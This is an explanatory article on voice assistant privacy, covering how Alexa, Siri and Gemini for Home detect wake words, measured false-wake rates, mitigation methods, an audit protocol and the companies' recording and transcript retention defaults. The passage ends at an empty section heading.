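# Voice assistants: accidental recordings, voiceprints, consent and deletion

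## How voice assistants listen, record and recognise speakers

A voice assistant is software that carries out spoken requests, such as playing a song, answering a question or switching off a lamp. It runs on smart speakers, phones, computers, televisions and cars. The best known are Amazon's Alexa, Apple's Siri and Google Assistant, which Google is now replacing with Gemini. A user normally starts a request with a wake word, a word or phrase such as "Alexa" or "Hey Siri" that makes the assistant start recording. The microphone has to stay on to detect the wake word, and most of the privacy problems with these products stem from this. A smart speaker in a kitchen picks up the voice of anyone in the room, including people who did not buy it, and the software sometimes mistakes another word for the wake word.

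### One request, from microphone to reply

An Echo, Amazon's smart speaker, is already processing sound before someone says its wake word, such as "Alexa". It holds the last moments of sound in an audio buffer, a short stretch of memory that it repeatedly overwrites, while a small program called the wake-word detector compares the sound with the acoustic pattern of the wake word. According to Amazon's *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy*, the device stores no audio and sends none to the cloud (Amazon's servers) until it detects the wake word or someone presses a button. "Stores" must exclude the buffer here, because Amazon also says that each upload contains a fraction of a second of audio from before the wake word.

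The most detailed public analysis of the wake-word detector is in *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?* Schönherr, Golla and colleagues (2020) took control of a first-generation Echo running software from October 2019 and decrypted its traffic. The model for the wake word "Computer" took up less than 2 MB, though detection kept the processor busy about half the time. The detector gave each candidate sound a score between 0 and 1, and a score above 0.57 started a recording. The software classed scores between 0.1 and 0.57 as near misses, with no light and no upload. While the device played music or carried a call, the threshold dropped to 0.43, so a sound that scored 0.5 would have started a recording during a song but not in a quiet room. These values belong to one old model, but any detector of this kind needs a threshold. A lower threshold means fewer ignored requests but more false wakes,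 which are activations when nobody said the wake word.

Once the score passes the threshold, the Echo's light comes on and the upload begins. The device sends the audio and a note of where the wake word should be in the stream. On the 2019 Echo, the audio began about half a second before the wake word. Users care about this step. *Privacy across the boundary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 412 people in China and found that perceived risk jumped when data left the home for the public network and when the provider passed them to a third party.

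The server then performs cloud verification, a second check for the wake word with a more powerful recogniser than the device can run. According to Amazon's *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs*, if this check finds no wake word, Alexa stops processing the audio and closes the stream. The filter is useful, but the audio has already left the house by the time it runs. In the tests by Schönherr and colleagues, a rejected activation lasted one to two seconds, and at least that much audio had reached Amazon by then. When the server also wrongly detected the wake word, the upload could easily last ten seconds or more. The light was a reliable indicator on the Echo, which sent microphone audio only while it was on. Traffic patterns suggested the same for the other brands, except for a Xiaomi speaker that seemed to upload near misses with no light showing.

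If the server confirms the wake word, a speech recogniser turns the recording into a transcript, in this case "set a timer". Other software works out what the text asks for, sets the timer and composes an answer. On the 2019 Echo, the answer came back as an MP3 file, the server sent the device a command to stop sending sound, and the light went out after playback. Unless the user has chosen otherwise, Amazon keeps the recording and the transcript under the user's account, and the user can play or read them in the Alexa app. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Malkin and colleagues in which many users did not know that the company stored their recordings permanently, or that they could review them.

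Some newer features let users continue a conversation without repeating the wake word. Joining Alexa+, the newest version of Alexa, turns on Follow Up Mode, which lets a user make a second request this way. Amazon acknowledges that Alexa may then mistake a remark to someone else in the room for a request. Google brought a similar feature to its home speakers in April 2026. *Gemini for Home Now Lets You Talk Without Saying 'Hey Google'* (Jungco, 2026) reports that the microphone stays active for a few seconds after each reply. A stray recording from those seconds may be as unintended as one from a false wake, although it is not a false wake in the usual sense because the device was not waiting for a wake word.

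### Which assistants are in use, and where they do the work

Amazon offers Alexa+ on compatible devices, in English only, and keeps the original Alexa on the rest. The wake-word detector runs on the device, while Amazon's servers normally handle verification, transcription and the reply. With Local Voice Control, some Echo devices can process commands for lights and plugs themselves while the internet connection is down, but they still send the recording to Amazon once the connection returns.

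Google is partway through replacing Google Assistant with Gemini. It set 4 September 2026 as the date it would start removing Assistant from Android phones, and users were losing it by the end of that month, according to Simons (2026), in *Google has started killing Assistant on phones in favor of Gemini*. Google will retire Assistant on speakers and displays on 2 August 2027, as Schenck (2026) reported in *Google Assistant will stop working on smart speakers and displays*. Its replacement on those devices, Gemini for Home, works on all Google Home and Nest speakers and displays released since 2016, according to Google's *Gemini for Home voice assistant*, and keeps "Hey Google" as the wake word.

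Google describes the old Assistant as splitting work between the device and its servers, much as Amazon does for its own assistant. In standby, the device checks snippets of a few seconds and sends none of them. After an activation, it sends a recording to Google's servers, possibly including a few seconds from before the wake word. Gemini for Home runs on the same speakers and responds to the same wake phrase, so the detector is presumably still on the device, though Google wrote its description for Assistant.

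An auditor also has to check which Google document applies. The *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) covers Gemini on phones, in browsers, in cars and on televisions, but does not list home speakers. Google stores queries to those speakers in a separate log, Home History, which has its own settings and help page, *Manage & delete your Gemini for Home activity*. A family with an Android phone and a Nest speaker therefore has two sets of controls to learn.

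Schönherr and colleagues found in 2020 that Apple, like the other large vendors, used a check on its servers to back up the wake-word detector in its speaker. *Balancing Usability and Compliance in AI Smart Devices* (De Clark, Bobkova and Shrestha, 2026) audited Siri on a MacBook Air in autumn 2025, but it examined settings and policies and deliberately excluded the inner workings. Neither study establishes which steps Siri runs on the device and which on Apple's servers as of late 2026, and the answer may differ between a phone, a laptop and a speaker. Finding out would require testing a specific device and software version and recording what data the device sends.

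### What remains after the reply

Up to three records may remain after a voice request: the recording, the transcript and, for some users, a voiceprint. "Voiceprint" is the legal and everyday term for a stored voice model used to recognise a person, and it does not imply that voices are unique. The transcript and the voiceprint are made from audio but can exist without it. The transcript is readable text. The voiceprint is a set of numbers computed from speech, and nobody could recover the words of the request from it. Deleting one of the three records removes the others only if the company has designed its deletion process to do so.

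Deleting one kind of Alexa data may or may not delete related data. If a user chooses not to save recordings, Amazon deletes the audio as soon as Alexa has processed the request, but keeps the transcript for 30 days after the last request in that conversation. The same setting also deletes the user's voiceprint, which Amazon calls a voice ID. Deleting a voice ID also deletes the recordings of any training phrases the user recited to create it. If Alexa learned the voice from ordinary conversation instead, those recordings stay in the user's history until the user deletes them there.

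Google does not use Gemini audio to improve its services by default, while a separate setting, Keep Activity, applies to transcripts, according to Notebookcheck. Amazon may keep records of what Alexa did in response to a request, such as setting a timer, even after the user deletes the request.

### Recognising the words and recognising the speaker

To set a timer, a voice assistant uses speech recognition to work out what someone said. This works for a stranger as well as the owner and does not need a voiceprint. To play "my" music, the assistant must also work out who is speaking, so it uses speaker recognition, which compares the voice with stored voiceprints.

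A person usually creates a voiceprint through enrolment, which involves speaking sample phrases so that the assistant can learn the voice. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), a ruling in a suit over voice ID, describes Amazon's process. A screen in the Alexa app asks the user to accept the terms of use and authorise Amazon to create, use, improve and store a voice ID. The user then reads the phrases aloud; one plaintiff spoke ten, and the other two spoke four each. According to the plaintiffs, no screen used the word "voiceprint". About 1.18 million Alexa users with an Illinois billing address enrolled between October 2017 and June 2023. Amazon stores each user's voice model in the cloud, updates it over time, and deletes it if Alexa has not recognised the voice for 18 months.

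Schönherr and colleagues explain that voice profiles on smart speakers do not affect whether the device wakes, because manufacturers want visitors to be able to use it. The feature is not meant for security either, since a similar voice or a recording can fool it. A household that enrols nobody therefore avoids voiceprints but can still be recorded, and enrolling one person does not prevent guests from being recorded. Recognition can still affect what happens to a request afterwards. On Gemini for Home, when a user has turned on both Home History and Voice Match (Google's speaker recognition), Google saves that person's queries in their Google Account, for 18 months by default.

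Wiretap law governs recording a conversation, and biometric statutes such as the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) govern making a voiceprint. A company needs separate consent for each, because consent to a recording does not cover a voiceprint.

### The people on the recording

The account holder is the person who registered the device and accepted its terms. They control the settings and can play back the account's recordings. These may include other speakers, meaning anyone recorded who did not register the device, such as a partner, child or guest. An Alexa device requires no sign-in or voice check, so other speakers may never see a privacy notice. Zhang and colleagues, reviewing earlier research, report that bystanders often have different worries from owners and lack the means to act on them.

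Children are usually other speakers too, and the law gives them extra protection. Amazon asks for a parent's permission before it completes a child's voice ID, which lets Alexa recognise the child on an ordinary Echo and switch to its children's version. Amazon warns that the parental controls do not apply when Alexa fails to recognise the child. Parents can avoid this by turning on the children's version for the whole device, which does not depend on recognising the speaker.

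Amazon and Google also have people review some interactions with their assistants. Amazon's reviewers check what the company calls an extremely small sample, for example to catch Alexa mishearing "Austin" as "Boston". Google's reviewers assess a subset of Gemini chats, and the company disconnects the chats from the user's account before sending them to outside contractors.

One person can hold several of these roles. Lorlie Tesoriero's husband bought and set up the Alexa device in their home. She never registered it, but she created a voice profile so that Alexa would understand her accent better. She later joined a lawsuit over false wakes, which happened one to three times per device per month, according to the plaintiffs' evidence. In the *Order Granting in Part Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington held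 that neither the profile nor her use of the device proved that she knew, before the suit began in 2021, that it might record conversations around it. Amazon therefore could not show that she had agreed to those recordings.

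## Measuring and reducing accidental recordings

The lawsuit that Lorlie Tesoriero joined includes a figure of one to three false wakes per device per month. At that rate, a device will accidentally record its household in most months, yet according to the plaintiffs, Amazon internally called false wakes "exceedingly rare". Laboratory tests have produced much higher rates, partly because the devices differ and partly because the units do. Some error rates are given per decision or per recording, and others per hour of speech or per month of ownership.

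### How a threshold turns sound into a decision

A wake-word detector scores short, overlapping windows of sound. In *Toward Elastic Speech Inference*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) describe a simple detector for the phrase "Hey Snips", which they built from an existing speech recogniser. The software converts the latest 1.5 seconds of sound into a list of numbers and measures how closely that list resembles an average of 40 recordings of the phrase. If the similarity reaches a set threshold, it registers a wake word. The window then moves forward by a tenth of a second and is scored again, producing 36,000 scores an hour. One "Hey Snips" pushes several neighbouring windows over the threshold, so the researchers counted these as a single event. They counted another only after the score had dropped below the threshold and at least a second had passed.

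A detector's scores for real and false wake words overlap. "Alexa" spoken across a noisy room may score lower than "a lesson" spoken next to the device, in which case any threshold low enough to accept the first also accepts the second. Engineers therefore measure two errors. False accepts per hour is the number of false wakes divided by the hours of sound that contained no wake word. The false reject rate is the share of genuine wake words that the detector misses. The two figures should be reported together, because a device that never woke would have no false accepts even though it missed every wake word.

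Kim, Choi and Kim looked for the threshold that missed the fewest wake words while keeping false accepts at or below 0.5 per hour. On fresh recordings, their full-size model made 0.47 false accepts per hour and missed 4.51% of wake words, while a compressed version made 0.26 per hour and missed 6.72%. The compressed version therefore made 21 fewer false accepts per 100 hours of speech but missed about two more wake words in every hundred. This trade-off is typical, although comparing two models does not isolate the effect of moving a threshold. Manufacturers have a commercial reason to prefer false accepts, because customers notice at once when a device ignores a request but may never notice a recording of a few seconds.

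### What the court's figures imply

In its March 2026 order in *Garner v. Amazon*, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington said that each device decides whether to wake about 2.4 million times a month, with an error rate of about one in a million. That is an average of 2.4 false wakes per device per month. If the decisions are independent, the chance of a month without a false wake is (1 − 1/1,000,000)^2,400,000, or about 9%, so the chance of at least one is about 91%.

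Independence is a poor assumption here, and the average is a weak guide to any one household. The court observed that a household might have false wakes every day if someone in it is called Alexa or drives a Lexus. Suppose that half of all devices average 0.4 false wakes a month and the other half 4.4. The overall average is still 2.4, but the share of devices with at least one false wake in a given month falls to about 66%.

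The result of 2.4 is within the plaintiffs' range of one to three. This is weak confirmation, since both figures come from evidence in the same case and may be based on the same Amazon measurements. The order also contains a third figure, that roughly one recording in 100 is a false wake. If a device has 2.4 false wakes a month and they make up 1% of its recordings, it makes about 240 recordings a month, or eight a day, which is plausible for a speaker in regular use. The same errors can therefore be reported as one in a million decisions or one in a hundred recordings.

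A rate of 2.4 million "decisions" a month is slightly less than one per second around the clock, whereas Kim, Choi and Kim's detector produced ten scores a second. Amazon must be counting something coarser than individual windows, so its one-in-a-million figure shouldn't be compared with an error rate per window.

The plaintiffs' total is harder to accept. They pointed to evidence of "hundreds of millions" of false wakes since Amazon introduced Alexa in 2014. Schönherr and colleagues cite a figure of more than 100 million Alexa devices sold by 2019. If 100 million devices were in use, one to three false wakes per device each month would total 100 to 300 million a month, or more than a billion a year even at the lowest rate. At that rate, a total below a billion over ten years would require an average of no more than about eight million devices in use. Either most of the devices sold were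 idle, or the total covers only some of the countries, years or recordings. The rate per device is the better figure for planning, because the count of decisions, at least, leads to the same rate.

### Playback experiments from 2019 and 2020

Two research groups measured false wakes directly by playing hours of speech to commercial smart speakers. The devices ran software that is now about seven years old, so the results are historical, but no later study discussed here repeats the test on Alexa+ or Gemini for Home.

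Schönherr and colleagues tested 11 smart speakers from eight manufacturers. Four were Echo Dots, one for each of the wake words "Alexa", "Computer", "Echo" and "Amazon". The others were a Google Home Mini, an Apple HomePod, a speaker with Microsoft's Cortana, three Chinese speakers and a German one. They stood in a soundproof chamber about a metre from a loudspeaker, with a light sensor taped over each indicator light. The researchers played 24-hour samples from five television series, four news programmes and four collections of recorded speech, each sample twice. When a light came on, they replayed the passage ten times to confirm that it triggered the speaker. Two reviewers then excluded every case in which someone had said the wake word or a related word, such as "Alexander".

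| Wake word | Distinct false triggers in 312 hours of material | Hours of material per trigger | Triggers from 24 hours of dinner conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cortana | 198 | 1.6 | 1 |
| Alexa | 100 | 3.1 | 1 |
| Computer | 80 | 3.9 | 3 |
| Amazon | 67 | 4.7 | 10 |
| Echo | 43 | 7.3 | 0 |
| OK/Hey Google | 23 | 14 | 7 |
| Hey Siri | 9 | 35 | 1 |

The counts are for distinct passages, not for every activation. Most triggers sounded like the wake word, such as "commuter" for "Computer", "OK, cool" for "OK Google" and "a city" for "Hey Siri". A car horn in *The Simpsons* triggered "Alexa", but six hours of environmental noise triggered nothing. Male and female voices produced similar numbers. Language mattered more, since the German "am Sonntag" ("on Sunday") resembles "Amazon" and is common in weather forecasts. The dinner conversations (last column of the table) were the only material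 recorded in real homes, and they supplied almost a third of Google's triggers but only one of the hundred for "Alexa". A test that used television alone would have ranked the devices differently.

Cloud verification removed about half of the false triggers for most wake words. Microsoft's was far stricter and accepted only eight of the 197 Cortana triggers that the researchers classified. The researchers could not see the servers' decisions, so they inferred them, mainly by assuming that the server had accepted any activation longer than two seconds.

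The group also predicted triggers by breaking words into phones, the smallest units of speech sound, and counting how many phones a word would have to substitute, delete or insert to become the wake word. The distance was the weighted sum of these changes divided by the number of phones. To set the weights, they played 50,000 English words in ten synthetic voices and noted which ones woke a speaker. The best weights were 0.24 for an extra sound and 1.30 for a missing one, so a detector easily tolerates extra sounds mixed in with the wake word's, but seldom missing ones. Of the 100 words closest to "Computer" by this measure, 32 woke the device. Applying the method to phrases from the dinner conversations, they found that "all acts of" could wake an Alexa speaker, "my cereal" a HomePod, and "fresh parmesan" an Echo Dot set to respond to "Amazon". The researchers published more than 1,000 verified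 triggers, which auditors can still use to stress-test speakers.

In *When Speakers Are All Ears*, Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues (2020) played 134 hours of dialogue from 12 Netflix series to seven speakers, twice in Boston and twice in London, mainly to see how often the devices woke and for how long. Across all the series, the Cortana speaker and a second-generation Echo Dot with the wake word "Echo" had the highest rates in Boston, at 0.40 false wakes per hour, followed by the HomePod at 0.38. The study's headline figure of 0.95 per hour is the highest rate for any device on any one series. The paper's results list it for the same Echo Dot during *Riverdale*, but the study's project page lists it for the Google Home Mini during *The West Wing*.

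The median length of these activations was four seconds or less on every device. One in ten lasted at least ten seconds on the HomePod, nine seconds on the Google Home Mini and eight seconds on the "Echo" device, which is enough for a sentence or two of private conversation. A few lasted up to 43 seconds, but each of those occurred in only one run. Unclear speech raised the risk. *Narcos*, for example, has much of its dialogue in Spanish and caused more false wakes per word than any other series. The researchers suspect that people who have strong accents or sit far from the device face more accidental recordings. The device with the wake word "computer" also made the opposite error, responding to only 12 of the 60 times the word occurred in the subtitles.

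The two studies got very different results for Apple's HomePod, which had nine triggers in 312 hours in one and 51 in 134 hours in the other, a rate about 13 times as high. Counting rules explain some of the difference. Schönherr and colleagues kept a trigger only if it worked again on replay, while Dubois and colleagues counted any that happened in either of two runs, and most of their false wakes recurred in fewer than a quarter of the repetitions. Dubois and colleagues also treated "Siri" without "Hey" as a false wake. Different programmes and software versions may account for the rest. Neither study is a safe basis for ranking brands. Advice on wake words would be unsafe too, because "Echo" did better than "Alexa" in one study and worse in the other.

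Both studies also suggest a higher rate of false wakes than the court's figures do. At one trigger per 3.1 hours, less than eight hours of television would produce Amazon's monthly figure of 2.4 false wakes, and many households watch that much in a few days. The detectors may have improved since 2019. Constant dialogue from a loudspeaker a metre away may also trigger more false wakes than the sound in a real room, or Amazon may not have recognised all of its false wakes. The published evidence isn't enough to tell which of these explanations are correct.

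### Remedies and their costs

The easiest remedy is a better wake word. Schönherr and colleagues recommend two-word phrases, since adding "Hey" takes the user almost no effort, but sounding different from common words matters more than length. In their test with synthetic voices, 38 words woke the Cortana speaker by resembling "Hey Cortana", while only 23 woke the device set to the much shorter "Echo". Some products also let the user change the activation threshold. Google added a sensitivity setting in April 2020, though turning it down leads to more missed requests.

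**A second detector on the device** can reject false wakes before any sound leaves the home. The first detector runs all day, so it has to be small. It can use a low threshold and pass every doubtful sound to a larger model, which runs only when there is a sound to check. Apple's researchers tested such an arrangement in *Streaming Transformer for Hardware Efficient Voice Trigger Detection and False Trigger Mitigation* (2021). The second detector uses memory and power and adds some delay. It also increases the number of missed requests, because a genuine request must pass both checks. If the first detector misses 2% of requests and the second misses 3% of the remainder, almost 5% are lost in total.

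Cloud verification can cut an accidental recording to a second or two, but that audio still leaves the home. Dubois and colleagues proposed moving the check onto the device. Schönherr and colleagues proposed keeping it on the server, but having the device transcribe the sound first and upload the wake word for checking only after detecting a command or question. Amazon also filters out its own advertisements and similar broadcasts. The 2019 Echo compared incoming sound with about 50 stored acoustic fingerprints, and the servers held many more. This stops a commercial from waking thousands of smart speakers at once, but the device also uploaded the matches, and Schönherr and colleagues warned that a company could use such data to build a record of what people watch.

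**A check after transcription** can use the words as well as the sound. In *Not All Speech Is Intent*, Saraswat, Neelagiri and Yadav (2026) tested such a check at Samsung on 3,667 real interactions, of which 1,309 were unintended. A language model estimated the probability that the user had not meant to wake the assistant, and the system silently dropped requests that scored above a cut-off. An extended version also stored patterns from earlier mistakes, which it inferred from what users did next, such as saying "stop" or repeating a command the assistant had ignored.

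| Cut-off | Version | False wakes stopped | Clear requests wrongly blocked | Noisy or otherwise difficult requests wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | Basic | 55.3% | 6.0% | 21.0% |
| 0.85 | With memory | 43.2% | 2.0% | 6.8% |
| 0.90 | Basic | 25.4% | 3.0% | 10.9% |
| 0.90 | With memory | 40.7% | 2.0% | 6.5% |

The basic version has the same trade-off as the threshold, but at a later stage. Raising the cut-off halves the number of genuine requests it blocks, but it also stops less than half as many false wakes. Adding memory improves this trade-off at a cut-off of 0.90, although the result looks better than it should because some of the test cases had supplied the patterns. Even with memory, about six in ten false wakes got through. The check needs a transcript, so it can keep the assistant from answering after a false wake but can't prevent the recording.

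**Speaker-dependent triggers** respond only to voices that the device knows. *Listening Alone, Understanding Together* (Srivastava, Basu and colleagues, 2026) describes an always-listening assistant designed to record only its owner. On a strict setting, its speaker recogniser accepted 0.8% of the two-second windows containing another person's voice, but missed about 12% of the owner's speech. (The paper also reports that it accepted 99.2% of the owner's speech, which cannot be right if it missed 12%.) A new window starts every 1.5 seconds, so an hour of other people's conversation contains 2,400 windows, and the assistant would record about 19 of them. A smart speaker that first required a wake word would make far fewer such errors. It would also ignore visitors, but it would still wake when its owner said something that sounds like the wake word, such as "a lesson". The household would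 have to create voiceprints to get this protection.

**Mute switches** work only while people use them. For *Blackout and Obfuscator* (2018), Chandrasekaran, Linden and colleagues interviewed 30 people in 24 households near an American university about silencing a speaker with its own mute button, a remote-controlled power socket, or a device that jams the microphone with ultrasound. Users found the mute button inconvenient because they had to walk over to a speaker they had bought to use hands-free. Some also did not trust it, because only the manufacturer knows what it does. Cutting the power requires no trust in the manufacturer, but the speaker then takes a long time to restart. Jamming starts and stops immediately but adds another device to the shelf. An early version of the jammer enclosed the speaker in a small cage, which people in the pilot study disliked partly because closing its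 door would show others that they were worried about privacy. Schönherr and colleagues suggested using a voice command instead. Saying "Alexa, please start ignoring me" would switch off the cloud functions until someone said "Alexa" three times in a row, which is unlikely to happen by accident.

**Visible and audible signals** give people a chance to stop a recording after a false wake has started it. The light is fairly dependable. Dubois and colleagues compared camera footage with the activity logs that Amazon and Google show their users, and the two agreed on 96.4% to 99.3% of false wakes, depending on the device. In four cases the light came on but the log showed nothing, and in three of those the network traffic suggested that the device had sent audio. People facing away from the device can miss the light. Everyone in the room could hear a tone, but it would also sound at every genuine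 request, and users who found it irritating would turn it off.

### Follow-up listening without a wake word

After a reply, Alexa's Follow Up Mode and the similar feature in Gemini for Home have to distinguish a second request from a remark to someone else, often with more than the sound alone. For example, "Turn that on" may be meant for the assistant or for someone standing by the lamp.

*Selective Attention System (SAS)* (Kim, Anjum and colleagues, 2026) describes an on-device detector that decides before transcription whether speech is meant for the device. Its three stages assess where the voice comes from, how the person is speaking (people tend to address machines more loudly and slowly), and what has happened in the conversation so far. On 60 hours of English speech with several speakers, the audio version caught 83% of the speech meant for the device, and 89% of the speech it passed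 on was meant for the device. Adding a camera raised these figures to 93% and 97%. Removing the conversation history from the camera version lowered its combined score for the two measures from 0.95 to 0.57. The data belong to the company that built the system, and the test set deliberately included ambiguous remarks, so history may matter less elsewhere. But history also helped in an earlier study by Rudovic and colleagues, cited in the paper, where using the previous request cut false alarms in follow-up conversation by 20% to 40%.

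On these figures, 11% of the speech that the audio version passed on was not meant for the device. The comparable figure for false wakes in the Garner order is 1% of recordings. The test was harder than everyday use, so the gap in everyday use is probably smaller. Still, a wake word is strong evidence of intent, and it is hard for the software to replace.

In *Training Intelligent Voice Assistant Wakeup with Controllable Synthetic Conversations*, Sowański, Leszczyński and colleagues (2026) found that several of their models recognised about 99% of requests that contained the wake word, but none recognised more than 79.4% of follow-ups without it. For comparison, they gave the same conversations to gpt-realtime-mini, an OpenAI voice model, with instructions to respond only when addressed. It caught all but one of the 299 requests, but stayed silent for only 18.6% of the speech that people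 directed at each other, producing 517 false accepts per hour. A general voice model is therefore no substitute for a trained detector, at least when it is guided only by a prompt. All the conversations were synthetic, and listeners rated them much less natural than real ones (2.7 against 4.2 out of five), so the error rates may not carry over to real homes. The models also decide only after a person has finished speaking, so a product that worked this way would have to capture the whole remark first. Whether that audio stayed in the home would depend on where the model ran.

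Until someone publishes measurements of the commercial features, a household that wants fewer accidental recordings has good reason to leave follow-up listening off.

### A test protocol for false wakes

An auditor can combine the methods of the two playback studies and correct some of their weaknesses.

1. **Fix the configuration.** Reset the device, register it to a new account, and write down the model, software version, language, wake word and sensitivity. Test with follow-up listening off, then repeat with it on. Dubois and colleagues found that Echo Dots responded less often to the same passages some months later, so a result belongs to one software version and one period.

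2. **Choose the sound.** Use unscripted conversation among several people as the main material, and add television, news, other languages, accented speech and household noise. Report a separate rate for each. The published list of known triggers is useful for comparing two versions of a product, but it must stay out of the hourly rate, because nobody's day consists of near-misses.

3. **Play it back.** Put the device in a quiet room about a metre from a good loudspeaker, at the volume of normal conversation. Play a genuine wake word at intervals to confirm that the device still responds. Play everything at least twice, since many false wakes do not recur.

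4. **Capture three signals.** Record the indicator light with a sensor or camera, save all network traffic, and download the account's activity history. The traffic is encrypted, so the auditor has to infer an upload from its volume. Dubois and colleagues recorded each speaker for an idle week and then during at least 135 spoken questions, and set the limit halfway between the largest idle peak and the smallest peak during a question. For the Echo Dot these were 8.9 and 15.5 kilobytes per second, which gave a limit of 12.2. The method failed on the HomePod, whose idle peaks were far larger than some of its uploads. Near-misses need attention too, because a device might upload without showing a light, as the Xiaomi speaker seemed to.

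5. **Count by a written rule.** Decide beforehand whether "Alexander" counts as a false wake and how far apart two activations must be to count separately. Have two people classify each case independently. Record how long each activation lasted and whether the server accepted it.

6. **Measure missed requests at the same settings.** Ask people of different ages and accents to say the wake word from several distances, with and without background noise. With 1,000 attempts and a false reject rate of 5%, the margin of error is about 1.4 percentage points either way.

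The rarer false wakes are, the longer a test must run to measure their rate. If false wakes occur independently at a constant rate, and a test of T hours produces none, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 3/T per hour. This "rule of three" follows from setting the chance of seeing no events, e^(−rate × T), equal to 5%. Amazon's 2.4 false wakes in a 720-hour month come to one per 300 hours. Showing with the same confidence that a device does better takes 900 hours with no false wakes, and longer if any occur.

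| False wakes during the test | Hours needed to show a rate below one per 300 hours, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 900 |
| 1 | 1,420 |
| 2 | 1,890 |
| 5 | 3,150 |

A good device can easily fail the shortest test, which requires 900 hours without an error. A device with half of Amazon's error rate would have only a 22% chance of passing, so it makes sense to plan for several thousand hours. Ten identical speakers can complete 900 hours of testing in 90 hours only if each hears different material, because speakers in the same room would all respond to the same phrases.

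The hours being compared must also be of the same kind. Amazon's month includes nights and empty rooms, while a playback test is almost all speech. If a household produces 60 hours of speech and television a month, 2.4 false wakes amount to one per 25 of those hours, and 75 hours of playback without an error would be enough to show a lower rate. That is one-twelfth of the playback needed if every hour of the month is counted, so an auditor should measure how many hours of speech and television a household produces or state the assumption.

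A trial in real homes avoids the conversion. For *Streaming Transformer for Hardware Efficient Voice Trigger Detection and False Trigger Mitigation*, Apple's researchers used both 2,000 hours of speech without the trigger phrase and a smart speaker in daily use in 80 households for two weeks. The household trial comes to about 26,900 device-hours, in which a product with Amazon's error rate would produce about 90 false wakes. That is enough to estimate the rate to within roughly 20%, or somewhat less precisely if a few households account for most of the errors. Everyone in those homes, including visitors, has to agree to the recording.

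## Deciding what to store, for how long, and who may listen

A better detector reduces accidental recordings, but the company still has to decide what to do with the rest, and with the far larger number that users meant to make. A false wake does little harm if the company deletes the audio within seconds, but if it keeps the audio for years, an employee, a relative or the police may eventually hear it.

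### On the device or on a server

A device that processes speech itself does not need to upload the audio. Amazon offered this on three models, the fourth-generation Echo Dot, the Echo Show 10 and the Echo Show 15, according to The Washington Times (2025). It withdrew the option, "Do Not Send Voice Recordings", on 28 March 2025 as it added generative AI to Alexa, according to SecurityWeek's *Amazon Ends Little-Used Privacy Feature That Let Echo Users Opt Out*. Amazon told PC Gamer and other outlets that the new features rely on its cloud's processing power, and that only 0.03% of customers had used the option. That figure is weak evidence of what customers want, because most Echo models never had the option.

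Amazon moved the affected customers to "Don't save recordings", a similar-sounding setting that protects them less. Every recording now goes to Amazon, which discards the audio after use but keeps the transcript for 30 days. Choosing the setting also deletes all earlier recordings, according to Amazon's *Delete Alexa Voice Recordings and Transcripts Automatically*. Amazon warns on its British help page, *Delete Alexa Voice Recordings Automatically*, that the setting may take up to 36 hours to work. An auditor could have checked the old option by monitoring the network for uploads, but nobody outside Amazon can observe whether it deletes a file.

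Apple divides Siri's processing between the device and its servers. According to Apple's *Siri, Dictation & Privacy*, the Siri settings on each device show whether it processes speech locally, so an auditor can check them before testing network traffic. When a request goes to a server, Siri may also send the names of the user's contacts, installed apps and smart-home accessories to help interpret it.

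In June 2026 Apple announced Siri AI, a rebuilt assistant that runs partly on the device and partly on Private Cloud Compute servers. Apple (2026) says that these servers do not store personal data or let anyone see it, and that outside experts can verify this. Claims Journal's *Apple Downplays Concerns Using Google AI Models Will Undermine Privacy* (2026) reports that the system now extends to other companies' data centres, including Google's. An Apple executive said that the company's devices can communicate only with software that Apple has signed. If that works as described, Google can host the servers without being able to read the requests. In the EU, Apple (2026) is offering Siri AI on Macs and its Vision headset but not on iPhones, iPads or watches, so a household there may have two versions of Siri that handle data differently.

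### Audio, transcript, both or neither

Audio reveals more than a transcript does, including who is speaking, how they sound and what is happening behind them. It is also the only way to check the transcript, since the text can still look sensible if Alexa mistakes one city's name for another. A transcript is enough to show users their history or continue a conversation, but it is much easier to search than audio. Storing neither audio nor transcripts protects the user best, though nobody can then check whether the device woke by accident.

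The three companies have chosen different defaults.

| | Amazon (Alexa) | Apple (Siri) | Google (Gemini for Home) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio, by default | Kept until the user deletes it | Not stored | Not saved |
| Transcripts, by default | Kept until the user deletes them | Up to two years | 18 months |
| Other choices | Delete both after 3 or 18 months, or do not save audio | Let Apple store audio too, for up to two years | 3 months, 36 months or no automatic deletion; 24 hours with history off |
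| Can transcripts outlive audio? | Yes, for 30 days after the last request if the user does not save audio | Yes, for up to two years | Yes, for the period the user chooses |
| Human review of audio | Opt-out | Opt-in | Opt-in |
| Human review of transcripts | On by default | On by default, for a subset | On by default, for some |

Amazon's main privacy page lists the choices but doesn't identify the default. De Clark and colleagues set up a new Echo Dot in autumn 2025 and found that Amazon kept recordings and transcripts indefinitely unless the user intervened. Apple's two-year period comes from a notice dated February 2026, before Apple announced Siri AI, and may not apply to requests that Private Cloud Compute handles. The Google column covers home speakers. On phones, Google keeps Gemini conversations for 72 hours even with history off, according to Notebookcheck.

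The longer a company keeps recordings, the more of them can be exposed. The court's figures in the Garner case imply about 240 recordings per device per month, 2.4 of them accidental. Without deletion, an account at that rate would hold about 720 records after three months, seven of them accidental; 4,320 after 18 months, 43 of them accidental; and 14,400 after five years, 144 of them accidental. A company that keeps transcripts only so that people can review recent requests would struggle to justify keeping them for more than a few months.

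Apple instead relies on separating the data from the person. It labels each request with a random identifier that changes several times an hour and has no link to the user's Apple Account. On 28 August 2019, Apple said that it kept data linked to such an identifier for six months (Apple, 2019), so the newer method makes one person's requests much harder to assemble, and probably harder to delete. Apple's instructions for deleting Siri history cover only the copies on the device. A random identifier also doesn't hide what is in the transcript, and a request to call someone by name may identify both the user and the person called.

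Google treats some people differently from the account holder. According to Google, Home History is off by default for teenagers above the local age of consent for data use, and locked off for younger children and for guests whose voices the device does not recognise. Google does not train its AI on these guests' audio or transcripts, but it does store their transcripts "temporarily" to fix technical problems, without saying for how long. Google saves the queries of people it recognises, so a guest benefits here from not having a voiceprint.

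### Training and the case for keeping recordings

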